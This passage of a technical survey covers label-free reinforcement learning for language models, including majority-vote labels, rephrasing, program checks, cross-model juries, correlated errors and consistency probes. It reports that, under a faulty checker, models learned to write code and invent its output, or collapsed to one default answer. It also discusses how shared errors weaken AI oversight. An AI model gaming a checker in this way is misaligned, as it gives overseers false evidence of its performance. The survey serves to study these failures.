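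Training on gold labels still worked better than training on votes. On all of MATH-500, the accuracy of a 64-attempt majority rose from 74.7% to 84.5% with gold labels but only to 77.2% with votes. Single-attempt accuracy rose by similar amounts, 26 points with gold labels and 24 with votes. Training on votes mostly made the model give its majority answer more reliably, as the sharpening account predicts.

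Misdirection within a step doesn't seem to explain the gap, since doubling the batch to 512 questions didn't clearly close it. Small errors may instead build up from step to step. Their sum would grow as the square root of the number of steps (an exponent of 0.5) if errors at different steps were unrelated, and in proportion to the number of steps (an exponent of 1) if they all pointed the same way. Over nine steps, the sum grew with an exponent of 0.594, compared with 0.540 when the directions of the same errors were randomly reversed and 0.762 for gold updates. The average cosine between errors at different steps was 0.03, which is small but more than chance. If it stayed at 0.03, the shared part of the error would overtake the unrelated part after about 33 steps (1/0.03).

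The runs lasted 26 steps and used a single Qwen model. Gupta and Joshi note that 44 of the 46 model-training studies in their survey used Qwen.

Keeping the labels current also mattered. When Wilson and colleagues scored the step-20 answers against votes from the untrained model, 33% of the majorities were correct, compared with 35% for current votes. But the older votes delivered only 63% of the gold update, while current votes delivered 98%. This is a drawback for methods that label a dataset once and then train on it repeatedly.

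### Errors that spread

Collapse looks like the opposite case, in which one error spreads to every question, as with the model that answered 0 to everything. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, collapsed models wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question. A larger batch does not protect against this kind of error.

Wilson and colleagues did not train for long enough to observe this, and their theory doesn't predict when it starts. They expect trouble when a model sees the same questions repeatedly, because the same errors then add up. He and colleagues found nearly the reverse. The small sets that stayed stable were the ones the model repeated most, up to 600 times. Their batches had only 32 questions, fewer than the roughly 40 to 65 at which the shared part of the gold signal becomes larger than the rest, but that alone doesn't explain why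 the small sets stayed stable.

Wilson and colleagues' data may explain why training on 32 wrong majorities helped, though. On questions with a wrong majority, the vote gradients still shared a direction, but the errors did not. The shared part was therefore mostly what gold labels would have taught. It could be as simple as finishing a solution and stating an answer, which would also fit Zhu and Kang's result.

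In controlled experiments, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026, *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*) trained two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 with a deliberately faulty checker. Random errors mostly slowed learning. One checker instead made a shared error, rejecting every correct answer written in English. It rejected almost everything at first, but Qwen3-1.7B-Base learned to answer in Chinese and recovered.

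Accepting wrong answers did more harm. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", the models learned to write code and make up its output, and accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a correct checker. Accepting any answer containing "Certainly" did less harm, with accuracy ending at 64.3%, because the model could add the word to valid reasoning. The outcome depended on how often the pattern appeared before training and on whether answers with it were better or worse than average. The checker's initial error rate predicted the outcome poorly. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the correct answer made fewer mistakes at first than one that accepted them on both sides, but it led to worse training.

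For logical tests, this makes a forecaster that always answers 50% a more serious problem than an occasional missed contradiction. Other questions can cancel the effect of a contradiction missed on one question, but a model can answer 50% to every question, just as it could write "python" in every answer, and that error is the same each time. Similarly, when comparing views, a mistake shared by a prose solution and a program on one problem may matter little, but a default answer such as 0 agrees across all views of all problems. Misconceptions common to many questions also cause shared errors.

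A test that wrongly fails good answers should mostly slow learning down, provided its mistakes are scattered. But if the model that writes the negations always mishandles claims containing "at least", the trained model may learn to avoid such claims.

Wilson and colleagues' method would also work for logical tests and agreement across wordings, though they didn't measure either. It needs gold labels for a few hundred questions and no training run. It describes only the current model's errors, so a developer would have to repeat it as training goes on.

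## Agreement across rephrasings, formats and models

If a model makes the same mistake every time it reads a prompt, sampling that prompt repeatedly can't expose the mistake, but comparing different views of the question might. This idea comes from co-training, which Avrim Blum and Tom Mitchell introduced in 1998 to recognise web pages for university courses. One view of a page was its own text, and the other was the text of the links pointing to it. Blum and Mitchell trained a classifier on each view, starting from twelve labelled pages. Each classifier then labelled the new pages it was surest about, both learned from the larger set, and the cycle repeated. The error rate fell to 5.0%, compared with 11.1% for classifiers trained only on the twelve labelled pages.

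Their theory requires each view to be sufficient, meaning that it contains enough to work out the label by itself. The views must also be conditionally independent given the label, so that once we know a page belongs to a course, its text doesn't help us predict its links. The text classifier's mistakes are then random with respect to the links, and the link classifier can learn the right rule in spite of them. Suppose the text classifier mistakes lab timetables for course pages. The link classifier can learn this mistake if the links to timetables all contain the word "timetable", but not if they look like the links to other non-course pages.

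Two prompts to one model usually meet the sufficiency condition, because a faithful rewording still contains everything needed to find the answer, but they rarely meet the independence condition. The same parameters produce both answers, so a model that fails to subtract the shared multiples of 3 and 5 in one wording will probably make the same mistake in another. A hard question also tends to stay hard when reworded. Agreement between such answers is therefore much weaker evidence than it seems, as the Bayes calculation for sources that copy each other showed. Co-training also starts from a few gold labels, which most of the methods below don't use.

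### Rephrasings

In *Co-rewarding*, a larger model, Qwen3-32B, rewrites each training question. The model in training attempts both wordings eight times, and the majority answer to each wording serves as the label for the other. Another version of the method keeps the original wording but takes the labels from a slowly changing copy of the model, the teacher. After each step, the teacher's parameters become

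teacher ← α · teacher + (1 − α) · current model

with α rising from 0.99 to 0.9999. The teacher is roughly an average of the model over the last 100 steps at first, and by the end it hardly changes. The table shows the accuracy (%) of Qwen3-8B-Base on MATH-500 after training on two sets of maths questions, MATH (7,500) and DAPO-14k (about 14,100).

| Source of labels | Trained on MATH | Trained on DAPO-14k |
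|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.4 | 72.4 |
| Majority answer to the same wording | 79.8 | 78.6 |
| Majority answer to the other wording | 81.2 | 78.4 |
| Teacher's majority answer | 80.8 | 80.6 |
| Teacher's majority answer to the other wording | 81.4 | 81.6 |
| Gold labels | 82.6 | 86.6 |

Part of the benefit of rephrasing on MATH came from having more questions. The model scored 80.2% when it trained on both wordings but each wording kept its own majority answer as its label, so swapping labels between wordings added only a point. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, swapping added 2.2 points.

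On DAPO-14k, swapping didn't prevent collapse. The paper suggests as an explanation that the MATH questions may allow more varied rephrasings. A simpler possibility is that the model learned a default answer, since a model that answers 0 to both wordings gets the full reward from swapped labels. The teacher version stayed stable on both datasets. With a teacher that never changed, accuracy on DAPO-14k dropped from 80.6% to 78.0%, which fits Wilson and colleagues' finding that out-of-date votes give less of the gold update.

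Swapping also pushes the model towards different answers to the same question when the wordings disagree. Suppose the model answers X in 60% of its attempts at the original question and Y in 30%, but X in 20% of its attempts at the rephrased question and Y in 40%, and the remaining attempts all give different answers. The attempts at the original then get a reward for Y, and the attempts at the rephrasing get a reward for X.

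Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Harmony*, choose one label for both wordings instead. If an answer has frequencies p₁ and p₂ in the two views, its score is their harmonic mean:

score = 2p₁p₂ / (p₁ + p₂) = (p₁ + p₂)/2 − (p₁ − p₂)² / 2(p₁ + p₂)

The right-hand side is the ordinary average minus a penalty for disagreement between the views.

| Answer | Original wording | Rephrased | Arithmetic mean | Harmonic mean |
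|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Y | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.34 |

Pooling all the attempts would pick X, and the harmonic mean picks Y.

The rule relies on the model giving the correct answer about equally often in every wording, while the frequency of a wrong answer varies. Wang and colleagues found that models tended to repeat correct answers across wordings more often than wrong ones. But forgetting to subtract shared multiples has little to do with wording, so the wrong answer 52 could be equally common in both views, and the harmonic mean would then keep it.

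They also offer a proof that the harmonic mean follows from an information-theoretic objective, which favours frequent answers and penalises those whose frequency depends on the wording. The proof replaces the entropy of an answer's average frequency with the average frequency itself, on the grounds that one rises with the other, but this can change the ranking once the penalty is subtracted. Take one answer with frequencies of 0.55 and 0.35 and another with 0.42 in both views. The uneven answer scores slightly higher on the harmonic mean (0.428 against 0.42), while the steady one scores higher on the objective (0.68 against 0.65). The harmonic mean is a sensible heuristic, but the proof doesn't show that it follows from the objective.

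In Self-Harmony, the model being trained also writes the rephrasings. It typically makes 16 ordinary attempts at a question and 16 in which it rewrites the question and solves the rewrite in the same response. The original question is still in the prompt, so the two views are less separate than they appear. A rewritten attempt earns a reward only if its final answer matches the label, and bad formatting reduces that reward. The reward is also meant to shrink if the rewrite changes too little, but the paper's formula seems to do the opposite, because its penalty grows as the answers to the two versions diverge.

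Wang and colleagues trained models on test questions without their answers, as in TTRL, and gave every label-free method the same number of attempts. These are the accuracies (%) on MATH-500.

| Model | Untrained | Majority vote | Swapped labels | Self-Harmony | Gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 42.7 | 64.6 | 64.7 | 69.6 | 71.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 60.2 | 75.8 | 76.5 | 78.5 | 83.4 |
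| Qwen3-8B-Base | 66.8 | 79.0 | 78.9 | 80.0 | 84.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 39.8 | 46.4 | 55.2 | 55.4 | 69.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 41.5 | 46.7 | 48.0 | 50.4 | 73.6 |

Across five models and six benchmarks, Self-Harmony came first among the label-free methods in 28 of 30 cases, including three ties and one win by 0.01 points. None of its runs collapsed. When other methods collapsed, the comparison used their best score from before the collapse, which makes Self-Harmony's results more convincing.

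Choosing labels by the harmonic mean instead of a majority vote adds only about a point of accuracy. With Qwen3-4B-Base, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 78.5% with the harmonic mean to 77.3% when each wording used its own majority answer, and to 76.5% when the wordings swapped majority answers. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 79.8%, 79.0% and 78.4% in the same three setups. Swapping was worse than not swapping, the reverse of the result in *Co-rewarding*, so differences of this size may not mean much. The harmonic mean helped most early in training. As the model became more certain, the two methods increasingly chose the same labels.

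Wang and colleagues checked whether the rewrites preserved the questions' meaning by giving 200 grade-school problems and their rewrites to two stronger models. GPT-4o solved 98.4% of the originals but only 87.3% of the rewrites, and Claude 4 Sonnet's scores were nearly the same. The gap suggests that about one in nine rewrites changed the problem or made it unsolvable, though Wang and colleagues take the results as evidence that the rewrites are reliable. One rewrite that they list as well-formed, about the cost of a new kitten, leaves out every price. The model in training may still get such a question right by going back to the original.

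### Programs and tools

A program gives a more distinct view than a rewording does, because a computer does the arithmetic. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* adds program checks to TTRL's vote. A verifier, a small language model trained for coding, turns each written solution into a short Python program and runs it. If the program's result matches the solution's final answer, that solution gets ω votes instead of one.

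Suppose five of eight attempts give the wrong answer 52, two give 46 and one gives 47, and each confirmed solution counts as ω = 5 votes. If the programs confirm both 46s and one 52, then 46 wins by ten votes to nine. If they also confirm a second 52, then 46 loses by thirteen to ten. The verifier judged only about 73% of solutions correctly, so such errors are common. On hard problems, where most attempts are wrong, a verifier that rejected everything might be as accurate. Because of the verifier's errors, counting only confirmed solutions worked less well than giving them extra votes.

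The verifier also writes the program from the solution, so the program isn't an independent attempt. If the program copies the solution's reasoning, it will compute 33 + 19 and confirm 52. It would reveal the mistake only if it counted the numbers directly. Such programs are better at catching arithmetic slips than at catching a wrong approach.

Checking with programs beat plain TTRL in all 15 combinations of five models and three maths tests, with an average gain of 1.5 to 2.9 points per model. The paper attributes the gains to verification rather than to knowledge from the second model, because that model alone scores only 1.7% on AIME 2024. An ablation in which the model being trained checked its own solutions supports this for two of three models.

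| AIME 2024 accuracy (%) | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain vote (TTRL) | 15.8 | 13.3 | 36.4 |
| Model checks its own solutions | 16.7 | 16.9 | 39.8 |
| Separate coding model checks them | 20.8 | 17.1 | 40.0 |

For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had the largest gain, most of the improvement disappeared without the coding model. Letting the model being trained use the tool while solving the problem, and then voting on the results, did worse than TTRL. The paper attributes this to bugs in the model's code mixing with errors in its reasoning, which voting can't separate.

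The check was much more effective on puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. In one, A says "B is a knave" and B says "A and I are different", which is possible only if A is a knave and B is a knight. For these puzzles, the verifier writes logical constraints for a solver program instead of writing Python code. Training with the check raised accuracy from 52.1% to 78.5%, while training on the plain vote lowered it to 48.6%. In the published example, the verifier translates the puzzle's own statements into constraints, so a wrong solution can pass only if the translation is also wrong.

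### Recovering the question from the answer

Another kind of check runs the task backwards. In DuPO, a 2025 method from She and colleagues, the model has to recover the original input from its own output. According to He and colleagues, the quality of that reconstruction becomes the reward for the original task. *SUDER* (2025) uses "dual self-rewards" to train models that both interpret and generate images. It either pairs the best-scoring output with the worst for preference training or uses the scores in GRPO.

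In the simplest case, a model translates an English sentence into French and back, and the reward depends on how close the result is to the original. This comparison can reveal lost information, such as a missing clause, but not an error that the model reverses when translating back. For example, a model that always translates "library" as "librairie", which means bookshop, and "librairie" as "library" will reconstruct the original word perfectly.

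The same can happen in maths if we hide a number in the question and ask the model to recover it. Suppose the question is how many positive whole numbers below 100 are divisible by 3 or by some hidden number, and the given answer is 52. No hidden number gives that answer, which a careful solver would notice. A solver that again forgets to subtract the shared multiples would subtract the 33 multiples of 3 from 52, see that the remaining 19 matches the number of multiples of 5, and correctly recover the 5. The backward task helps only if the model doesn't make the same mistake in both directions.

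### Votes among different models

Models from different developers come closer to the independence that co-training requires, though they still share many errors. RLCCF, a method in He and colleagues' survey, takes a vote among several models and weights each model's votes by how many of its attempts gave its most common answer. Suppose each of three models makes eight attempts. The first answers X seven times and Y once, the second answers Y four times and X twice, and the third answers Y five times. Y wins a plain count by ten votes to nine, but with weights of 7, 4 and 5, X wins by 57 to 48. The weighting helps if the more consistent model is usually right, but it also lets one model that repeats a wrong answer outvote two others.

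Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, tested whether agreement between models could select correct answers before using that agreement for training. Qwen3-235B wrote 12 candidate solutions to each problem. Other models each solved the problem once, without seeing the candidates, and Liu picked the candidate that most of them agreed with. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, this was right 56.7% of the time, the highest score possible with those candidates. Taking the most common answer among the candidates gave 36.7%, and asking one model to score the candidates gave 30.0%. On GPQA, a graduate-level science test, agreement between models scored 35.9% and the most common answer 33.3%, while the highest possible score was 53.0%.

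Liu also compared juries of different models with juries of repeated samples from one of those models, keeping average skill the same. The mixed juries were 12.5 to 16.7 points more accurate on AIME 2024, but the difference on AIME 2025 and GPQA was between −0.8 and +3.6 points. On AIME 2024, the level of agreement separated right majorities from wrong ones more clearly in the juries of repeated samples, which matters for any method that drops questions with weak majorities.

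For the training experiment, the model wrote eight solutions to each of 6,000 GSM8K problems. For each problem, Liu kept up to two solutions whose final answers matched the label, and fine-tuned the model on them. The labels came from the model's own majority vote, the consensus of three other models, or the answer key. The table shows the change in accuracy, in points.

| Source of labels | 1.5B model, MATH-500 | 1.5B, GSM8K | 7B model, MATH-500 | 7B, GSM8K |
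|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own majority | +1.5 | −2.3 | +9.0 | +3.7 |
| Three other models | +4.5 | −1.3 | +8.5 | +5.7 |
| Gold labels | +5.5 | +0.3 | +10.5 | +1.7 |

Training the smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on the other models' labels gave most of the gain on MATH-500 that gold labels gave, while training it on its own votes gave much less. But Liu trained only once in each condition, and the three-point gap is 15 problems out of 500. Two of the other models, DeepSeek-Math-7B and Mathstral-7B, are maths specialists several times its size, so their labels may have been better because the models were more accurate rather than because their errors were different.

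With the larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, the other models' labels lost their advantage on MATH-500. They were slightly behind the model's own votes there, according to the table, and also behind on GPQA, although Liu writes that they matched or beat its own votes on every benchmark. Liu explains the narrower gap by saying that a stronger model's own majority is already a reliable label. On GSM8K, the other models' labels beat gold labels by four points, which suggests that single runs can vary by several points by chance.

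### A second model's likelihood

For writing and advice, where votes are hard to count, Gorbett and Shirazi (2026), in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, use a second model's probabilities instead. The reward for a token is the log-probability that this model, the verifier, assigns to it:

rₜ = log p_verifier(xₜ | prompt, x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

The method trains with GRPO but computes the advantages separately at each position, so every token gets its own Φ. This comparison is strange because the fortieth token of one response may be a name and the fortieth token of another a comma, which is usually easier to predict regardless of which response is better.

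Gorbett and Shirazi trained models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on instructions without any preference labels, using a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model as the verifier. Two language models judged the responses to 805 test prompts, and the trained models won 52.5% to 71.4% of comparisons with the versions they started from. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the win rate was 55.8% when the verifier had random weights, at least 59.2% with trained verifiers, and 70.0% with the best one. Larger verifiers generally worked better. Because random weights contain no knowledge of what a good response looks like, some of the gain must have come from something other than the verifier's knowledge.

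By the definition used so far, the verifier is a reference model, because its likelihoods decide what the other model should learn. Gorbett and Shirazi are right to call the method label-free, but it isn't reference-free. If the reward is the log-probability of the whole response y, its average value is

E[log p_verifier(y)] = −KL(p‖p_verifier) − H(p)

where p is the distribution of the model in training, KL measures how far it is from the verifier's distribution, and H is its entropy, which measures how varied its responses are. Raising the reward therefore makes the model more like the verifier and also less varied. Suppose the verifier gives response A a probability of 0.6 and response B 0.4. Copying those proportions earns an average reward of −0.67, while always choosing A earns −0.51. Gorbett and Shirazi accept that long training might make a model imitate the verifier's style or settle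 on a few responses. They saw neither problem, but they didn't train for long.

Rho-1 also uses a reference model's likelihoods, but on text from an outside corpus, which can contain facts that the model in training hasn't learned. Here the model learns only from its own responses, which the verifier scores. If the verifier has learned a misconception, responses that repeat it get higher rewards, and there is no outside text to correct them.

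A vote among other models is also a kind of reference, since their judgement supplies the labels. But with three models, at least two usually have to make the same mistake for a wrong answer to win, while a single verifier can pass on any of its misconceptions. Liu found that a vote doesn't beat the best member when the members' abilities are very unequal, though without gold labels a developer seldom knows which member is best.

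## Errors that pass consistency checks

A consistency check can catch a wrong answer only if the model, or another model, sometimes answers differently. On some questions, a model gives the same wrong answer every time, even if it was never trained on a check. Researchers can count these errors by testing a fixed model against gold labels.

### Wrong answers that never vary

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call a wrong answer a self-consistent error if the model gives it in every attempt. They took the model's greedy answer, which it produces by always choosing the most probable next token, and sampled 15 more answers with some randomness. They treated two answers as equivalent if each implied the other. A wrong greedy answer was a self-consistent error if all 16 answers were equivalent, and an inconsistent error otherwise.

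One study tested nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on science and trivia questions. It counted inconsistent errors, which change when the model is sampled again, and self-consistent errors, which stay the same. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. Resampling therefore misses a larger share of the errors in larger models.

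Tan and colleagues then tested four kinds of error detector. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B on the science questions. Each value is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Detector | What it uses | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | Average log-probability of the answer's tokens | 0.82 | 0.63 |
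| Self-judgement | Probability of "True" when asked if the answer is right | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | Variety of meanings among sampled answers | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe | The model's activations, with gold labels for training | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Probe plus a second model | Activations of both models, with gold labels | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Semantic entropy cannot detect self-consistent errors because it is zero when all the sampled answers agree. It therefore never rates such an error as more suspicious than a correct answer. The other detectors don't compare samples, but they also did much worse on self-consistent errors.

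The last row is Tan and colleagues' own method, the cross-model probe. It runs the first model's answer through a second model, trains another probe on the second model's activations, and takes a weighted average of the two probes' scores. The idea came from comparing Qwen2.5-14B with Llama-3.1-70B. Llama consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen made a self-consistent error. That figure probably overstates the models' independence, because Llama is five times as large and knows more, and because the count leaves out questions where Llama usually but not always gave Qwen's wrong answer.

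A larger second model improved detection more. On the science questions, the score for detecting Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors rose from 0.825 to 0.845 with a 3-billion-parameter Llama and to 0.879 with the 70-billion-parameter one. When the second model was Qwen2.5-72B, the best weighting gave the smaller model's probe no weight. Much of the gain therefore comes from using a more capable model, and both probes need gold labels. Using the method to select training data would bring back a reference model.

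### Reasoning makes mistakes more alike

Models that reason at length before answering make fewer mistakes, but their mistakes are more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, showed this by comparing Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off, which kept the parameters the same. Each model answered each question eight times, and Althoubi measured the chance that two wrong answers to the same question match. In the earlier example, the wrong answers were 52, 52 and 47, so one of the three pairs matches.

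This chance was higher with reasoning in all ten comparisons, which covered two model sizes and five benchmarks. On MATH-500 it rose from 0.38 to 0.51 for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 0.30 to 0.49 for the 32-billion-parameter model. The questions a model gets wrong with reasoning may be unusual, so Althoubi repeated the comparison on questions the model got wrong at least twice in each mode. The chance was still higher with reasoning in all nine cases.

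Majority voting lost little overall, because reasoning also reduced the share of questions on which fewer than half the attempts were right, from 36.9% to 13.6%. But a rule that drops questions with weak majorities should catch fewer of the remaining errors, since more of them now have strong majorities.

Althoubi also found no benefit from weighting votes by the model's confidence. None of the seven weighting methods beat a plain majority vote in any of 280 comparisons across eight models and five benchmarks, after correction for the number of tests. For Qwen3-8B, a more probable answer was more likely to be right with reasoning off but more likely to be wrong with reasoning on.

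Althoubi also cites a 2026 study by Ding in which GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the GPQA questions where more than 80% of its answers agreed. When Ding shuffled the order of the options, the accuracy of the majority answer fell from 50% to 29%, so some of the agreement must have come from a bias towards certain positions. The 48% is a rough figure because the data came from students' separate runs, with no record of the exact model version.

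Comparing models by their consistency can also mislead. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) asked ten models to produce something with a given property and then to judge, in a separate call, whether it had that property. In one test, the model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the right answer, and then answers its own question. The models that agreed with themselves more often were more likely to repeat physician-confirmed medical mistakes, even after adjustment for benchmark scores. Paleka and colleagues had found roughly the opposite for forecasters, where the more consistent ones tended to be more accurate. Ten models are too few to settle the matter, but whether more consistent models make more or fewer mistakes seems to depend on the task.

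### Mistakes that different models share

A vote among models from different developers can miss errors because models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this in the answers of several hundred models to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and four options per question, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. On another, with 349 models and mostly ten options, the figure was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% for random choice.

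Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more on their errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they shared neither. Some of this agreement may come from the questions, since a question with one very tempting wrong option will mislead unrelated models in the same way. Whatever the cause, a vote among models won't catch an error that most of them share.

Suppose two models are each right 70% of the time on four-option questions and get questions wrong independently of each other. If they choose the same wrong answer in a third of the cases where both are wrong, the formula for two agreeing sources gives a 94% chance that an answer they agree on is right. If they do so in 60% of those cases, the chance falls to 90%. The drop is modest because the calculation still assumes that one model being wrong doesn't make the other more likely to be wrong.

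That assumption fails too. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had language models judge which of two responses was better, and measured the correlation ρ between the judges' errors. They converted it into an equivalent number of independent judges:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Hossain and colleagues' main panel had ten judges, made from five open-weight models with two prompts each. The average correlation was 0.21, which makes the ten equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. The formula behind this estimate describes how much averaging reduces random variation, and they warn that it doesn't predict the accuracy of a majority vote.

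Three frontier models from different companies, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. When two judges with 92% accuracy and that correlation agree on a label, it is wrong about one time in 20, compared with about one in 130 for independent judges.

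The frontier models' errors were nearly uncorrelated with those of the open-weight models (a correlation of 0.07), so a mixed panel provided more independent evidence. The mixed panel was still less accurate on the main benchmark (91.5%) than the three frontier judges alone (93.3%), because the open-weight judges were much weaker.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that the problem grows with ability. Their measure, CAPA, compares how often two models choose the same option with how often they would if their errors were independent and evenly spread:

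CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two models that are each right 70% of the time on four-option questions should agree on 52% of them by chance. If they agree on 76%, their CAPA is 0.24/0.48 = 0.5. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The more accurate groups had higher CAPA.

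Goel and colleagues also trained stronger models on labels from weaker ones, the weak-to-strong setting that Shen and colleagues had in mind. The strong model gained more on tasks where the two models were less similar. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, but it weakened to −0.35 after adjusting for the gap in accuracy between the models, so similarity explains only part of the gain.

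Correlations between pairs of models can't show how often a whole group fails together. Suppose three models each get two of four questions wrong. If the first misses questions 1 and 2, the second misses 1 and 3, and the third misses 1 and 4, all three fail on question 1. If the third misses 2 and 3 instead, they never all fail on the same question. The correlation between the errors of every pair is zero in both cases.

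| | Model A wrong on | Model B wrong on | Model C wrong on | All three wrong on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First case | 1 and 2 | 1 and 3 | 1 and 4 | 1 |
| Second case | 1 and 2 | 1 and 3 | 2 and 3 | None |

In both cases, each pair of models shares exactly one error, as independence predicts, so every pairwise correlation is zero. But a unanimous wrong answer is possible only in the first case. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 developers on problems from MATH-500. All 67 failed on 5.2% of the problems, while the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%.

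Those 5.2% are only 17 problems, and a mistake in the answer key would look just like a failure by every model. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checks for this on a different task, making rough estimates of quantities. Two models' average errors on the same question had a correlation of about 0.65. An audit marked 5.5% of the official answers as doubtful, but removing them changed the average error per question by only 5.3%, so a faulty answer key wasn't the main cause.

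Shared error varies by subject. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models, and those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77. This correlation is harder to interpret because chance affects every forecaster alike. Two perfect forecasters who both give an event a 60% chance will have the same error whether or not it happens.

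### Why something other than truth can be consistent

Repeated and shared mistakes are failures of particular models, but contrast-consistent search (CCS) has a more basic problem. CCS looks for a probe that gives opposite answers to a claim and its negation. Burns and colleagues justified it by arguing that truth has consistency properties that few other features in a model are likely to share. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that every yes/no feature of a question can have these properties.

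The proof takes two lines. Let h be any rule that gives each question a 1 or a 0, and let the probe output p⁺ = h for the "Yes" version and p⁻ = 1 − h for the "No" version. The two terms of the CCS loss are then

(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² = (h + 1 − h − 1)² = 0

min(p⁺, p⁻)² = min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

The second line is zero because either h or 1 − h is 0. The total loss is zero, and no probe can have a lower loss.

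For example, a probe that answers "Yes" whenever the question has an even number of letters gives that answer to both "Are cats mammals?" and "Is the Earth flat?", which have 14 letters each, with complete confidence and no loss. A second theorem extends the result to probes that give intermediate probabilities. For any probe and any set of yes/no answers, another probe gives those answers with the same loss, provided the confidence term treats 0 and 1 alike (the original term favours low probabilities). Burns and colleagues already knew that CCS could not detect a swap of true and false for every question at once, which is a special case of this result. The loss also allows a separate swap for each question, because it never compares one question with another.

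The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training will find them. A CCS probe is a simple function of the activations, and the model may not represent the number of letters in a form that such a function can detect. The feature CCS finds depends on what is prominent in the activations, and Farquhar and colleagues argue that nothing in the method ensures that this feature is truth.

More logical rules would help up to a point. If the probe also had to handle "A and B" correctly, counting letters would soon fail. But we could give any answers to simple claims that are logically unrelated, work out the compound claims from those answers, and pass every logical test. A consistent flat-earther's beliefs would pass too. Farquhar and colleagues expect language models to represent many such sets of beliefs, since knowing what different political groups, cultures and famous people think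 helps predict what they write.

One experiment tested whether CCS could tell positive film reviews from negative ones using Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. In one version, the prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and added "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" at random. The CCS probe then predicted Alice's opinion accurately, and its predictions depended little on the review. The same happened with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the activations vary most and does not use consistency. CCS and PCA generally gave similar answers, so the consistency term seems to contribute little.

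The prompt almost encourages the model to copy Alice, though T5-FLAN-XXL, an instruction-tuned model, did not do so until the prompt repeated her view several times. Farquhar and colleagues also point out that the probe may only have detected whether the word after "Alice thinks it is" matched the word at the end. Under either explanation, the probe would not be detecting truth.

### Tests on less convenient data

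Canavan and colleagues tested whether similar failures occur with more realistic data and a wider range of methods. They used CCS and PCA probes, prompts with no examples or with randomly labelled ones, and bootstrapping in place of internal coherence maximisation (ICM), which needs more compute. They also trained a probe on gold labels for an easy task, picking the larger of two numbers, to see whether it would work on harder tasks. Most experiments used Llama-3.1-8B.

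In the first test, the model saw one correct and one incorrect solution to a grade-school maths problem and had to pick the better one. The researchers then added the sentence "I'm not sure, but a professor said the answer is", followed by the answer from a randomly chosen solution. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 points. Adding exclamation marks and question marks to one solution changed the accuracy of most methods by less than 5 points, and writing it in a different tense changed it by less than 2. Cues that are more noticeable to the model do more harm, and an expert's opinion is very noticeable.

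The second test used no artificial cue. It used LIAR, a set of political statements that fact-checkers had rated, in which factual accuracy and political leaning are unrelated. When the prompt asked for political leaning, every method's labels matched political leaning better than accuracy. When the prompt asked whether the statements were correct, all but one method's labels still matched political leaning better. In a similar test on news comments, most methods labelled toxicity even when the prompt asked about sexually explicit content.

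This complicates any plan to train on coherent labels. A set of labels that marks every left-wing statement true can be perfectly coherent, and the labels will predict one another well. The sun poem result showed that ICM can't find a concept that isn't salient to the model. Here the model probably represents accuracy, but another concept is more salient.

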